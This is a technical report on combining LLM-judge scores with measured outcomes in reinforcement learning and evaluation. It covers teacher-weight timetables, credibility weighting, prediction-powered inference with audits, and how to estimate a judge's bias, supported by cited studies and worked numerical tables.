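If the guide is strong, any timetable may withdraw its help too soon. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) returned to the simulated network with a better-prompted LLM. A term in the training objective pushed a much smaller agent to copy the actions the LLM recommended. The researchers then reduced this term at each training interval, either by subtracting a constant or by multiplying it by 0.99. With both methods, the agent reached the LLM's level and then got worse as the guidance faded, though the decline was slower with multiplication.

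Six other changes to the training method didn't make the agent consistently better than the LLM either. An agent that learned from outcomes alone for 50,000 episodes never consistently outperformed one that had copied the LLM for 240 episodes. The agent's own experience was a worse guide than the LLM throughout training, and a fixed timetable shifts weight to that experience anyway. The LLM recommended actions rather than scoring them as a judge does, but a very good judge would present the same problem.

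Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, studied the opposite case, in which the model being trained soon overtakes its teacher. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, already trained on the tasks, guided a 7-billion-parameter student through simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. In the linear timetables, the teacher's weight reached zero after 20 to 80 of the 150 training updates. The researchers compared these with an adaptive rule,

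w = max(1 − student's recent success rate / teacher's success rate, 0),

which withdraws the teacher for good once the student catches up. The table shows the percentage of tasks each student completed. The averages in the first two rows are worked out here from the separate scores.

| Teacher's weight | Household | Shopping | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero throughout (outcomes only) | 63.0 | 61.2 | 38.0 | 54.1 |
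| One throughout | 55.2 | 61.2 | 18.5 | 45.0 |
| Linear, zero at update 20 | 83.9 | 74.0 | 47.1 | 68.3 |
| Linear, zero at update 40 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 29.7 | 59.6 |
| Linear, zero at update 60 | 76.3 | 68.5 | 45.1 | 63.3 |
| Linear, zero at update 80 | 77.9 | 68.8 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| Adaptive | 84.4 | 76.3 | 48.4 | 69.7 |

Every timetable had a better average than never using the teacher, and keeping the teacher throughout was the worst choice. The table is weaker evidence about which timetable is best. The science score was 29.7 when guidance ended at update 40 but above 45 when it ended at update 20 or 60, which is unlikely if the end date has a gradual effect. Huang and colleagues tested each trained student three times but don't report repeating the training, so chance variation in training probably explains some of the differences. The 1.4-point gap between the best timetable and the adaptive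 rule is too small to mean much.

Other comparisons also favour lowering the weight, by smaller margins. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score on mathematics benchmarks of 45.6 when a teacher's weight fell linearly to zero, 44.1 when it stayed constant and 43.4 with a leading outcome-only method. In *AlphaSAGE* (2025), a system that searches for stock-trading signals, lowering the weights of two auxiliary rewards led to higher annual returns than keeping them constant, and a linear timetable (7.62%) did about as well as an exponential one (7.56%).

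Sudden withdrawal can be disruptive, though. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gave a model scoring checklists to read while it wrote its answers, and found that removing them on a sigmoid timetable worked best. When *RISE-RL* (2026) reran the method on two models, the reward collapsed after most of the help disappeared at around step 100, and had only partly recovered by step 500. Some of the drop is unsurprising, because the early rewards were for answers written with help.

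### Bias that remains in the estimate

These experiments reveal little about a judge's shared bias. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a judge that adds 0.10 to every score doesn't change the comparison. Agrawal and colleagues prove that uniform shifts in a learned reward also have no effect on training in their method. But a developer who wants to know how often a skill succeeds needs the absolute level of the scores to be right, and the judge's bias can stay in that estimate long after the timetable has lowered the judge's weight. The calculations below are this report's own and use the same judge as before (b = 0.10, τ² = 0.01 and K = 10.5).

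If the judge's weight never falls below a floor f, the estimate keeps a bias of f × b however many outcomes arrive. A floor of 0.10 leaves a bias of 0.01 and some of the judge's item-level error, so the typical error never falls below 0.014. Outcomes alone would reach that accuracy after 1,050 observations. The evidence rule lowers the judge's weight below 0.10 after 95 outcomes, and from then on the floor is too high.

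If outcomes are counted separately for each item, the judge's estimate gets all the weight on a new item, because that item has no outcomes yet. A developer therefore doesn't need to set a minimum weight to keep the judge's estimates in use for new items.

Bias can also persist in a running average. Suppose the system blends one outcome with the judge's score at each step, and the developer averages all the blended scores so far. If the judge has a bias of 0.1 and its weight starts at 1 and halves every 50 steps, the weight is 0.001 at step 500, and that step's blended score has a bias of only 0.0001. But the average of all 500 scores has a bias of 0.0145, because the judge's weights add up to 72.6, which is 14.5% of 500, and the average keeps that share of the judge's bias.

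Under the evidence rule, the judge counts for only as much as 10.5 outcomes, and the bias after 500 outcomes would be 0.002. The running average is even less accurate than the outcomes alone, with a typical error of 0.027 compared with 0.020. The judge's total contribution has almost stopped growing by step 500, but only further steps can dilute it, so the average's bias doesn't fall to 0.001 until about step 7,300.

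The simplest remedy is to store outcomes and judge scores separately and blend them only when someone needs an estimate. Applying the step-500 weight to the average of all 500 outcomes leaves a bias of 0.0001. A moving average that gives each new score 1% of the weight is less effective. Its bias at step 500 is about 0.002, but it depends mostly on the last couple of hundred outcomes, so its noise stays at about 0.03.

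### Early choices

Early scores also affect which outcomes a developer sees. Suppose an agent has two skills for the same task. The first succeeds 65% of the time, and the judge scores it 0.80. The second succeeds 70% of the time, but the judge scores it 0.60. An agent that always picks the skill with the higher estimate will start with the first. Outcomes pull that estimate down towards 0.65, which is still above 0.60, so unless the first skill has an unlucky run, the agent never tries the better one. By step 500, the judge's scheduled weight is 0.001, but the second skill's estimate is still the judge's 0.60 because it has no outcomes.

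The evidence rule can lead to the same choice, but it gives the judge a weight of 1 for the untried skill, so the developer can see that the estimate rests entirely on the judge. The developer couldn't tell this from the timetable's weight of 0.001.

A shared bias can do more lasting damage if it makes the judge too harsh than if it makes the judge too generous by the same amount. If the judge scores everything too high, outcomes lower the estimates of the skills the agent has tried, and the untried ones start to look better, which gives the agent a reason to try them. If the judge scores everything too low, the first skill to succeed rises above the others, and the agent may stay with it.

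An early training signal can also keep affecting a model after its weight is lowered. *PhysEDA* adds a reward for chip layouts that a physical rule favours. The reward depends only on changes in a score from one state to the next (potential-based shaping), so it leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight. However, the paper warns that in a training run of limited length, too strong a signal early on can steer the model towards layouts that score well under the rule but not in the simulator. Lowering the weight later could let the model correct this, but by then it may explore too little to do so. The learned reward in *From Connectivity to Rewards*, by contrast, changes which policy is best for as long as it has any weight.

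### The same timetable with plentiful and rare outcomes

The timetable that halves the judge's weight every 50 steps gives the judge and the average of the outcomes a weight of one half each at step 50. How good this weighting is depends on how many outcomes have arrived. The table compares an item for which the developer has seen every outcome (n = 50) with one for which only 2% are visible (n = 1).

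| At step 50 | All outcomes seen, n = 50 | 2% seen, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's weight, timetable | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's weight, evidence rule | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Bias, timetable | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Bias, evidence rule | 0.017 | 0.091 |
| Mean squared error, timetable | 0.0061 | 0.058 |
| Mean squared error, evidence rule | 0.0035 | 0.018 |
| Mean squared error, judge alone | 0.020 | 0.020 |
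| Mean squared error, outcomes alone | 0.0042 | 0.21 |

The timetable lowers the judge's weight too slowly when there are 50 outcomes. Its bias is almost three times the evidence rule's, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. If there is only one outcome, the timetable lowers the weight too quickly. It has less bias than the evidence rule, but only because it gives half the weight to a single success or failure. Its mean squared error is about three times the evidence rule's, and the developer would do better to ignore the outcome.

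The two mistakes are not equally costly. If w* is the best weight for the judge, using w instead adds

(w − w*)² × (b² + τ² + σ²/n)

to the mean squared error. The second factor is large when outcomes are few, because σ²/n is large. Here the timetable adds 0.0026 with 50 outcomes and 0.039 with one, about 15 times as much. A developer who doesn't know how many outcomes will arrive should therefore prefer a slow timetable to a fast one.

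Both situations can occur in the same run, as with the common and rare skills in the previous section. Tasks differ in a similar way. In the mathematics experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, one pass through the training data reduced the share of problems without any reward from 45.6% to 39.9% in the easier collection, and from 82.9% to 78.2% in the harder one. If a timetable had ended guidance at that point, the model would have had no reward to learn from on most of the harder problems. The researchers use a learned reward only when every sampled attempt at a problem fails, regardless of the training step. Their method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one.

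### Tuning on an earlier run

If the developer has already completed a similar run, a timetable tuned on it may do nearly as well as the evidence rule. For example, the timetable above gives the judge exactly the right weight at step 50 if 10.5 outcomes have arrived by then, which means that the developer sees about 21% of outcomes. If outcomes keep arriving at that rate, the timetable later lowers the judge's weight faster than the evidence rule does, but by then the outcomes are accurate enough for this to matter little. At step 100, the timetable's typical error is 0.083, compared with 0.082 for the evidence rule, and it is never more than about 7% higher at any point in the run.

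A developer who knows the rate can do better still. If a share q of outcomes arrives steadily, the expected number after t steps is qt, and the ideal timetable is

w = K / (K + qt).

This schedule is the evidence rule with the expected count in place of the actual one. In the long run, it falls more slowly than an exponential curve. It works well when the new run has the same judge, outcome noise and observation rate, and when that rate is similar for every item. A company that retrains the same model on the same tasks every month might meet these conditions.

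A fixed timetable gives the judge the wrong weight once the judge improves. If the developer halves the judge's errors, K rises to 42, and the best weight for the judge after 10.5 outcomes is 0.80. The old timetable still sets it to 0.50, which gives a typical error of 0.079 instead of 0.063. The typical error with the old judge was 0.100, so the developer gets only a little over half of the available improvement until somebody retunes the timetable.

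Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on how well a preset timetable transfers. They tested ATOD, an existing method that lowers a teacher's weight on a predefined schedule, with three pairs of teacher and student. It helped with one pair and did harm with two others that were not very different. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student completed 61.2% of tasks on average under ATOD, compared with 53.0% when trained on outcomes alone. With a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the same student completed 49.7%, below that 53.0% baseline. A 14-billion-parameter student with the smaller teacher completed 47.7%, compared with 61.9% on outcomes alone. The schedule may not be the only cause of these differences, because ATOD also changes how much each turn of a task counts.

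Tuning also removes some of the simplicity that made the timetable attractive. Huang and colleagues had to train with four different end dates to find the one that nearly matched their adaptive rule. In the persuasion study, Liu and colleagues warn that a developer can't choose the weight of the extra reward from the reward during training, because that reward is part of what the weight distorts. The developer has to compare runs on fresh outcomes, which could have been used to estimate K instead.

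## Keeping the judge and correcting it with audits

A developer can also keep the judge permanently and use measured outcomes to estimate its error. In an audit, the developer obtains the true outcome, or a label from a trusted source, for a case the judge has scored. If the judge approves 75% of a random sample and only 64% of the sample succeeds, the judge overestimates the success rate by about 11 points. The developer can subtract that error from the judge's average approval rate over thousands of other cases. On this view, the judge doesn't need to be phased out, because a small audited sample removes its bias while its scores on the many other cases still reduce noise.

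### The corrected average

The standard method is prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for scientific studies with a few real measurements and many machine predictions. The method assumes nothing about how accurate the predictions are, so it also suits an LLM judge.

Suppose a developer wants to know θ, an agent's success rate over all its cases. The judge scores N cases, and the developer audits n others drawn at random from the same population. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) writes the estimate in this form:

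estimate = λ × (mean of J over the N cases) + (mean of Y − λJ over the n audited cases).

λ, usually between 0 and 1, controls how much the judge's scores count. With λ = 0, the estimate is just the average of the audited outcomes. With λ = 1, it is the judge's average score minus the judge's average error on the audited cases. The original method used λ = 1, which can be noisier than using the audits alone if the judge is poor. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added λ to prevent this.

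The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ. If μ is the judge's average score over the whole population, the first term averages λμ and the second averages θ − λμ, so the λμ cancels and θ remains. This holds even if the judge is badly biased or useless. But the audits must be a random sample. If the developer audited only the cases that the judge approved, the judge's average score on the audited cases would not be μ, and the λμ terms would not cancel. The developer also has to choose λ without looking at the audited outcomes.

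For example, suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time, and the judge approves 95% of its successes and 45% of its failures. The judge therefore approves 80% of the 2,000 cases it scores, 10 percentage points above the true success rate. The developer audits another 100 cases, of which 64 succeeded and the judge approved 75. The audits alone give an estimate of 0.64. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 0.80 + 0.64 − 0.75 = 0.69, which is closer to the true rate of 0.70. The judge approved only 75% of the audited cases, compared with 80% overall, which suggests that the audited sample was harder than average, and the correction adjusts for that.

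### Choosing λ

The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

variance = λ² · Var(J)/N + Var(Y − λJ)/n.

Expanding the last term gives Var(Y) − 2λ · Cov(J, Y) + λ² · Var(J). The total is smallest at

λ* = Cov(J, Y) / [Var(J) · (1 + n/N)],

where it equals

(Var(Y)/n) × [1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)],

with ρ the correlation between the judge's scores and the outcomes. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the covariance as the success rate times the gap between the judge's approval rate for successes and its overall approval rate. Here that is 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.105. The variance of the verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so λ* = 0.105/(0.16 × 1.05) = 0.625.

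| Method | Estimate in this sample | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, uncorrected | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Audits alone (λ = 0) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.041 |
| Best λ (0.625) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.038 |

With the best λ, 100 audits are as accurate as 145 would be without the judge. The gain is modest because ρ², which reflects how well the judge separates successes from failures, is only 0.33. Scoring more cases would hardly help, since the variance can't fall below (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y)/n however large N becomes. The judge's shared bias doesn't affect the variance, because adding 0.10 to every score changes neither Var(J) nor the covariance.

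The developer has to estimate λ from the audits themselves. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this loses almost no precision in large samples, where the tuned estimate is essentially never worse than either the audits alone or the full correction. But with only 15 audits, the estimated λ in the example would typically be off by about 0.25 (calculated for this report). Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, makes the estimate of λ more stable by pulling it towards a target value, and offers software that reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb from simulations, Arawjo recommends using a judge when ρ² is at least 0.4 and discarding it below 0.2.

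A judge that agrees closely with people still needs correction. Arawjo simulated statistical tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many numerical measures of agreement, false positives were most common when the judge agreed almost perfectly with human raters. This is probably because a precise judge with a small bias produces narrow error bars around the wrong number.

One substitute for correction is to mix some true outcomes with uncorrected predictions. This takes fewer resources but has a clear weakness. *MemReward* (2026) trained a model with true rewards on 20% of questions and predicted rewards on the rest, and the model performed nearly as well as one trained with true rewards throughout. But the paper tested only random prediction errors. If the predictions had all been 0.10 too high, the average reward would have been 0.08 too high.

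The other is to remove a bias that the developer merely presumes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed a supposed preference for length from a judge's rankings of summaries, and the share of the best summaries it recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43. Human raters had confirmed that longer summaries in that collection were better.

### How many audits to keep

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the variance formula into a way to plan a study in two stages. The judge first scores all N cases, and people then review a random n of them. Kim starts from n*, the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge. The two-stage design is equally precise when

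1/n* = (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N.

The table applies this to a study that would otherwise need 200 human reviews. The row for ρ² = 0.7 and 2,000 judged cases is Kim's example, and the other figures come from the same formula.

| ρ² | Reviews needed, 400 cases judged | Reviews needed, 2,000 judged | Reviews needed, unlimited judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.33 | 161 | 139 | 134 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
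| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The last column is n*(1 − ρ²). A better judge lowers this minimum, but only a perfect one would bring it to zero. Unlike a fixed timetable, this approach bases the need for outcomes on the precision the developer wants and how well the judge predicts, rather than on the date.

The main risk is that the pilot study overestimates ρ². If the pilot estimate was 0.7 and the true value was 0.5, the 65 reviews would be worth only about 126 instead of the intended 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value. The design also treats human ratings as the truth, although reviewers often disagree. Reviewing more of the kinds of cases that the judge predicts poorly saves a little more, up to 12.9% in Kim's calculations.

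### Corrected judges in practice

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested correction on 4,961 prompts that people had sent to the website Chatbot Arena. Five versions of an assistant answered each prompt: a standard Llama model, a rerun of it, a larger model, a version with different instructions, and one that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano judged every answer. GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, supplied the trusted labels, so these labels are a stronger model's opinions rather than measured outcomes.

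The researchers used a small labelled sample to fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected labels. They then averaged the converted scores and added the average remaining error in the labelled sample, so the curve replaced λJ in the formula above.

| | Raw judge scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a version's average score | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 95% intervals that contained the true value | 0% | about 95% |
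| Pairs of versions in the right order | 90.9% | 94.4% |

The correction changed the level of the scores far more than the ranking, which the raw judge already got mostly right. With labels for 5% of answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score every answer.

The 14-fold saving seems to depend on fitting the curve to one version's answers and reusing it for the other four, because labelling 5% of one version's answers gives the same figure. Reusing the curve failed for the unhelpful version, where the converted scores overstated the average by 0.31. The researchers recommend checking each new version with 50 to 200 labels, which by this report's calculation would reduce the saving to between 9-fold and 12-fold.

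They also compared their method with the one in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which reduces each score to a verdict and corrects for how often the judge's verdicts are wrong. On a separate set of paired answers, their curve had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the verdict method. But when successes made up 30% of the labelled sample and 51% of the cases of interest, the curve's estimate was off by 0.14, while the verdict method's error stayed within about 0.007. An unrepresentative audit sample can therefore add more bias than it was meant to remove.

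Many evaluation platforms don't sample at random. Arena, which ranks models by asking users to choose between two answers, favors comparisons that are informative or that users will like. Human votes are still scarce. In October 2026, the data were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

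The method, PP-Rank, divides each audited comparison's contribution by the probability that its pair of models was chosen. A comparison with a 2% chance of selection counts 50 times, which makes up for the similar comparisons that the platform skipped. PP-Rank can also use a different λ for each pair, giving the judge less weight where it predicts people badly.

The researchers tested it in a simulation with real prompts, answers from ten models and the averaged scores of ten LLM judges. A reward model stood in for the human voters. Each run had 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the judges scored, and 90% of the votes compared two of the five models leading at the time. For simplicity, the researchers used one λ for all pairs.

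PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error by 35.6% compared with using the votes alone, about as much as collecting 56% more votes would. When the test concentrated votes on finding the best model, PP-Rank identified that model with the required confidence in 74% of runs, up from 52%. Ordinary PPI++ ignores the uneven sampling, and for at least one pair of models its nominal 90% intervals never contained the true difference. PP-Rank's intervals contained the true difference at least 88% of the time for every pair.

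A platform can take the benefit as lower costs instead. In a second simulation, with invented voters, PP-Rank matched the precision of votes alone while spending 53% less on running models when the judge knew the exact probability of each preference. The saving was 14% with a judge halfway between that and a useless one, and close to zero with the useless one. A platform can reduce its audits but has to keep some, however good its judge. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of asking people about a pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep improving at the usual 1/√n rate, because human preferences are themselves noisy.

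### One average or many items

Correction and credibility weighting both combine a judge's estimates with measured outcomes. Correction suits estimating an average over many cases without bias, while credibility weighting suits estimating each item separately, with some bias in exchange for less noise.

If a skill has only a few outcomes, requiring zero bias makes the typical error much larger. With one audited outcome, and the judge from the example above scoring an unlimited number of the skill's other attempts, correction with the best λ still has a typical error of 0.38, because the one outcome is so noisy. The credibility blend in the running example had a typical error of 0.135. With ten outcomes, the typical error is 0.12 for correction and 0.10 for the blend.

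Correction can make even an average less accurate if the judge is about right overall. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, point out that the variance of a corrected estimate can't fall below the unpredictable part of the outcome variance divided by n, the number of audits. The judge's uncorrected average has no such minimum. In the example with 2,000 judged cases and 100 audits, the uncorrected average would be more accurate than the corrected one if the judge's bias were below about 0.037. But a developer needs a good number of audits to tell a bias of 0.03 from one of 0.10.

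For an average over many items, however, correction works better than blending. In the earlier example with 1,000 skills and ten outcomes for each, the blended estimates were 0.051 too high on average, while a corrected average has no such bias.

### Subtracting the bias before blending

The developer can also use the two methods in sequence, first subtracting the judge's measured bias from its scores and then blending the corrected scores with each item's own outcomes. In the running example, the correction raises K from 10.5 to 21. After ten outcomes, the weight on outcomes is 0.32 instead of 0.49, and the typical error of the blend is 0.082 instead of 0.101. The weight on outcomes reaches 0.9 after 189 observations instead of 95. A corrected judge should therefore keep its weight for about twice as many outcomes.

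This assumes that the developer knows b exactly. Suppose instead that the developer estimates b from m audits, each measuring a single outcome of a different skill. The gap between score and outcome has variance σ² + τ² = 0.22 across audits, so the estimate of b has variance 0.22/m. That error carries over into every corrected score, and K becomes 0.21/(0.01 + 0.22/m). With fewer than 22 audits, subtracting this estimate makes this judge's scores less accurate.

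The remedy is to apply credibility weighting to the bias itself, subtracting only a share of the measured gap. If the developer expects a bias of about 0.10 in an unknown direction, the best share is m/(m + 22). The table, calculated for this report, compares the two approaches.

| Audits, m | K, subtracting the whole gap | K, subtracting the best share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not possible | 10.5 |
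| 10 | 6.6 | 12.4 |
| 22 | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 20.6 |

A hundred audits thus achieve most of the possible gain for every skill at once, including those with no outcomes of their own.

The same step corrects the average over 1,000 skills. If the developer uses all 10,000 outcomes to measure the average gap between scores and outcomes, then subtracts that gap from every score, the corrected scores have the same average as the outcomes. Any blend of the two also has that average, which removes the excess of 0.051. Actuaries adjust class rates similarly.

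Li and Ignatiadis combine the methods more fully. Their procedure computes a corrected average for each item, then moves it towards the judge's average for that item. It uses the data on all items together to choose how far to move each average. They prove that this choice approaches the best available as the number of items grows.

The judge's scores on individual attempts thus cancel some of the noise in the outcomes, and its average for the item serves as the estimate to blend with them. If the judge in the running example could also predict individual attempts with ρ² = 0.33, the effective outcome noise would fall from 0.21 to 0.14. With b known, K would be about 14 instead of 21, and the typical error after ten outcomes would fall again, from 0.082 to 0.077 (calculated here). K falls in this case because the outcomes have become more informative, even though the judge is no worse than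 before.

### Relying more on learned estimates in training

Some reinforcement learning researchers argue for giving learned estimates more weight than is now usual, as long as outcomes keep those estimates accurate. The estimates come from a critic, a model that predicts the final reward of an unfinished attempt. Most methods for training LLMs run every attempt to the end to obtain the reward, and use a critic only as a baseline for comparison, if at all.

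*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write proofs for about 5,200 olympiad problems. A full attempt could take 50,000 tokens. On some problems, the method stopped the model after a further 10,000 tokens and used the critic's prediction in place of the final reward. A problem qualified only after the model had solved it at least once and the critic's recent error had fallen below one threshold across all problems and a stricter one on that problem. On a quarter of the qualifying problems, the model still ran to completion as an audit, which measured the critic's error and supplied new data for training it.

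The share of problems that relied on the critic rose to about 70% by step 200. This shift towards the learned estimate runs opposite to the timetables in the previous section, and it happened because the researchers kept checking that the critic had become accurate.

On 60 test problems, the method passed the best score of GRPO, the group-comparison method described earlier, using 2.5 times less computation to generate text. It eventually reached 20.6%, compared with 18.5% for GRPO. An LLM graded the proofs in both training and testing, so the final rewards are themselves a judge's scores.

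Checking the critic problem by problem seems to have been essential. In a variant that used the critic on every problem once its average error was low enough, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% between steps 30 and 40. The same setup with the per-problem check reached 15.3% at step 40, when it was using the critic on only 18% of problems.

The audits mattered less. Without them, the best score was 18.7% and training was slightly less stable, though with 60 test problems a gap of two points could be chance. The audits may have mattered less because, as in GRPO, errors shared by all attempts from the same starting point cancel. But the critic was far from perfect at telling such attempts apart. At step 80, its advantages for them had a correlation of only 0.39 with those based on final rewards.

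Wen and colleagues don't subtract the critic's bias. They use its prediction where its measured error is small and the real reward elsewhere. Hu (2026), in *CREDO*, applies a correction in the style of prediction-powered inference to the separate actions of an AI agent. A judge scores the situation before and after each action, and a small model converts those scores into c, the predicted change in the agent's chance of success. For a random selection of actions, the system restores the saved state and replays the task several times from before and after the action, which gives a measured change, Δ. If an action had probability p of selection, its corrected value is

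c + (Δ − c)/p if the system replayed it, and c if it did not.

Suppose the predicted change is 0.2, the true change is 0.1, and the probability of a replay, p, is one quarter. A replayed action then gets 0.2 + 4 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.2 on average, and an action without a replay gets 0.2. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.1, the true change. Individual corrected values are very noisy, but training averages over many of them.

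Hu has not yet tested the method on language agents, but has worked out every possible result in a two-decision model where the correct training signal is 0.113. All versions below had the same replay budget.

| Predictions | Correction | Average signal | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | yes | 0.113 | 0.93 |
| Always zero | yes | 0.113 | 1.67 |
| Perfect with the sign reversed | yes | 0.113 | 3.88 |
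| Perfect with the sign reversed | no | −0.113 | 0.07 |

Without correction, the reversed predictions steadily push training in the wrong direction, and their low variance makes them look reliable. Correction restores the right average, but the variance is more than twice what it would be with no prediction. The formula has no λ to reduce such a judge's influence, so the small model that converts the judge's scores into predictions has to do this. That model learns from past replays, so it should come to ignore or reverse scores that point the wrong way.

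## Whether the judge's error can be measured

The evidence rule needs a value for K, which depends on how wrong the judge is. Actuaries can estimate their K from claims alone, because several years of claims from many clients show how much each client's record varies and how much the clients differ. A judge's scores contain no comparable information about their own error, so a developer has to compare them with outcomes.

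### Pairing scores with outcomes

The developer starts with a sample of items that have a judge's score and several outcomes each. For every item, the developer subtracts the average outcome from the score to get a difference, D. The item's true value appears in both numbers and cancels, which leaves the judge's error and the noise in the outcomes. With n outcomes per item (worked out here),

mean of D = b

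variance of D = τ² + σ²/n.

The developer estimates the outcome noise, σ², from the variation among outcomes of the same item. If a share p of an item's n attempts succeeded, the estimate for that item is p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1), and the developer averages these estimates over all items. Subtracting σ²/n from the variance of D then gives τ².

The table shows invented data for eight skills with 20 attempts each.

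| Skill | Judge's score | Successes | Success rate | Difference, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 14 | 0.70 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 12 | 0.60 | +0.24 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 16 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.65 | +0.32 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 15 | 0.75 | +0.03 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 11 | 0.55 | +0.12 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 17 | 0.85 | −0.12 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 14 | 0.70 | +0.05 |

The differences average 0.10, which is the estimate of b, and their variance is 0.0207. Outcome noise has a variance of 0.212 per attempt, or 0.0106 for an average of 20 attempts. Subtracting this gives τ² = 0.0207 − 0.0106 = 0.0101, so K = 0.212/(0.0100 + 0.0101) = 10.5, as in the running example.

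A developer who skipped the subtraction would count chance variation in the outcomes as the judge's error and get K = 6.9. With only one outcome per skill, the same mistake would put K below 1, and the developer would drop a useful judge almost immediately.

Eight skills are too few to measure the judge's error precisely. The estimate of b has a standard error of 0.05, and its 95% interval, from −0.02 to 0.22, is too wide to show whether the judge is too generous. The estimate of τ² is even less reliable, and it can be negative when there are few items. With 100 skills, the standard errors would be about 0.014 for b and 0.003 for τ².

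If the total number of outcomes is fixed, the best way to measure b is to spread them over as many items as possible. Measuring τ² takes repeated outcomes on the same item, and the best number per item is roughly σ²/τ², or 21 in the running example (worked out here).

The sample also has to be representative. The skills with the most outcomes are often those the judge rated highly, because the agent used them more. High scores are partly due to chance errors in the skill's favor, so such a sample makes the judge look more generous than it is. If the skills' true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 and only the higher-scoring half have outcomes, the developer would estimate b at about 0.16 instead of 0.10.

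### What a wrong K costs

If an operator measures τ² correctly but assumes that b is zero, K comes out as 21 instead of 10.5. The table shows the effects of this and other mistakes in the running example after ten outcomes.

| K used | Weight on outcomes | Remaining bias | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.79 | 0.021 | 37% |
| 5.25 | 0.66 | 0.034 | 11% |
| 10.5 (correct) | 0.49 | 0.051 | none |
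| 21 | 0.32 | 0.068 | 11% |
| 42 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 35% |

Doubling K raises the mean squared error by only 11%, because the error is a quadratic function of the weight. At the bottom of such a curve the slope is zero, so a small change in the weight has almost no effect. More exactly, using r times the correct K raises the mean squared error by at most

(r − 1)² / 4r,

whatever the number of outcomes (worked out here). That is 12.5% for a K that is twice or half the right value, and 56% for one that is four times or a quarter of it. Actuaries reached a similar conclusion long ago. Mahler (1986), in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters*, found the results of credibility weighting "relatively insensitive to misestimates of k".

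This tolerance applies to one item at a time. The operator who ignores b leaves a bias of 0.068 instead of 0.051 in every estimate, always in the same direction. The error of an average over 1,000 skills is nearly all bias, so ignoring b raises the squared error by 75%. An operator who deploys every skill with an estimate above some threshold has a similar problem, because the extra bias can only let more weak skills through.

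Setting K too high is therefore more harmful than setting it too low. Using either half or double the correct K makes the estimate for each item 11% worse, but using half leaves half as much bias. An operator who is unsure of K and will average the estimates should choose a value on the low side.

### Bias in yes-or-no verdicts

For a judge that only approves or rejects, b is rarely a single number. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) describe how Meta monitors the judges that evaluate its customer-service agents. They use two rates, the share of true cases that the judge detects and the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. The expected share of flagged cases is

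false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true share.

The judge from the previous section approves 95% of successes and 45% of failures, so it overestimates the success rate of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time by 10 percentage points. With the same two approval rates, it overestimates by 20 points for an agent that succeeds half the time, is exactly right at 90%, and slightly underestimates above that. Its estimate also changes only half as much as the true success rate, because its two approval rates differ by 50 points. If an agent improves from 70% to 80%, the judge's overall approval rate rises from 80% to 85%.

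A developer who knows both rates can reverse the formula and recover the 70% as (0.80 − 0.45)/0.50. But dividing by 0.50 doubles any noise in the approval rate, and errors in the two rates add more noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise by estimating the agent's failure rate and the judge's two rates together, while keeping the judge's rates within limits.

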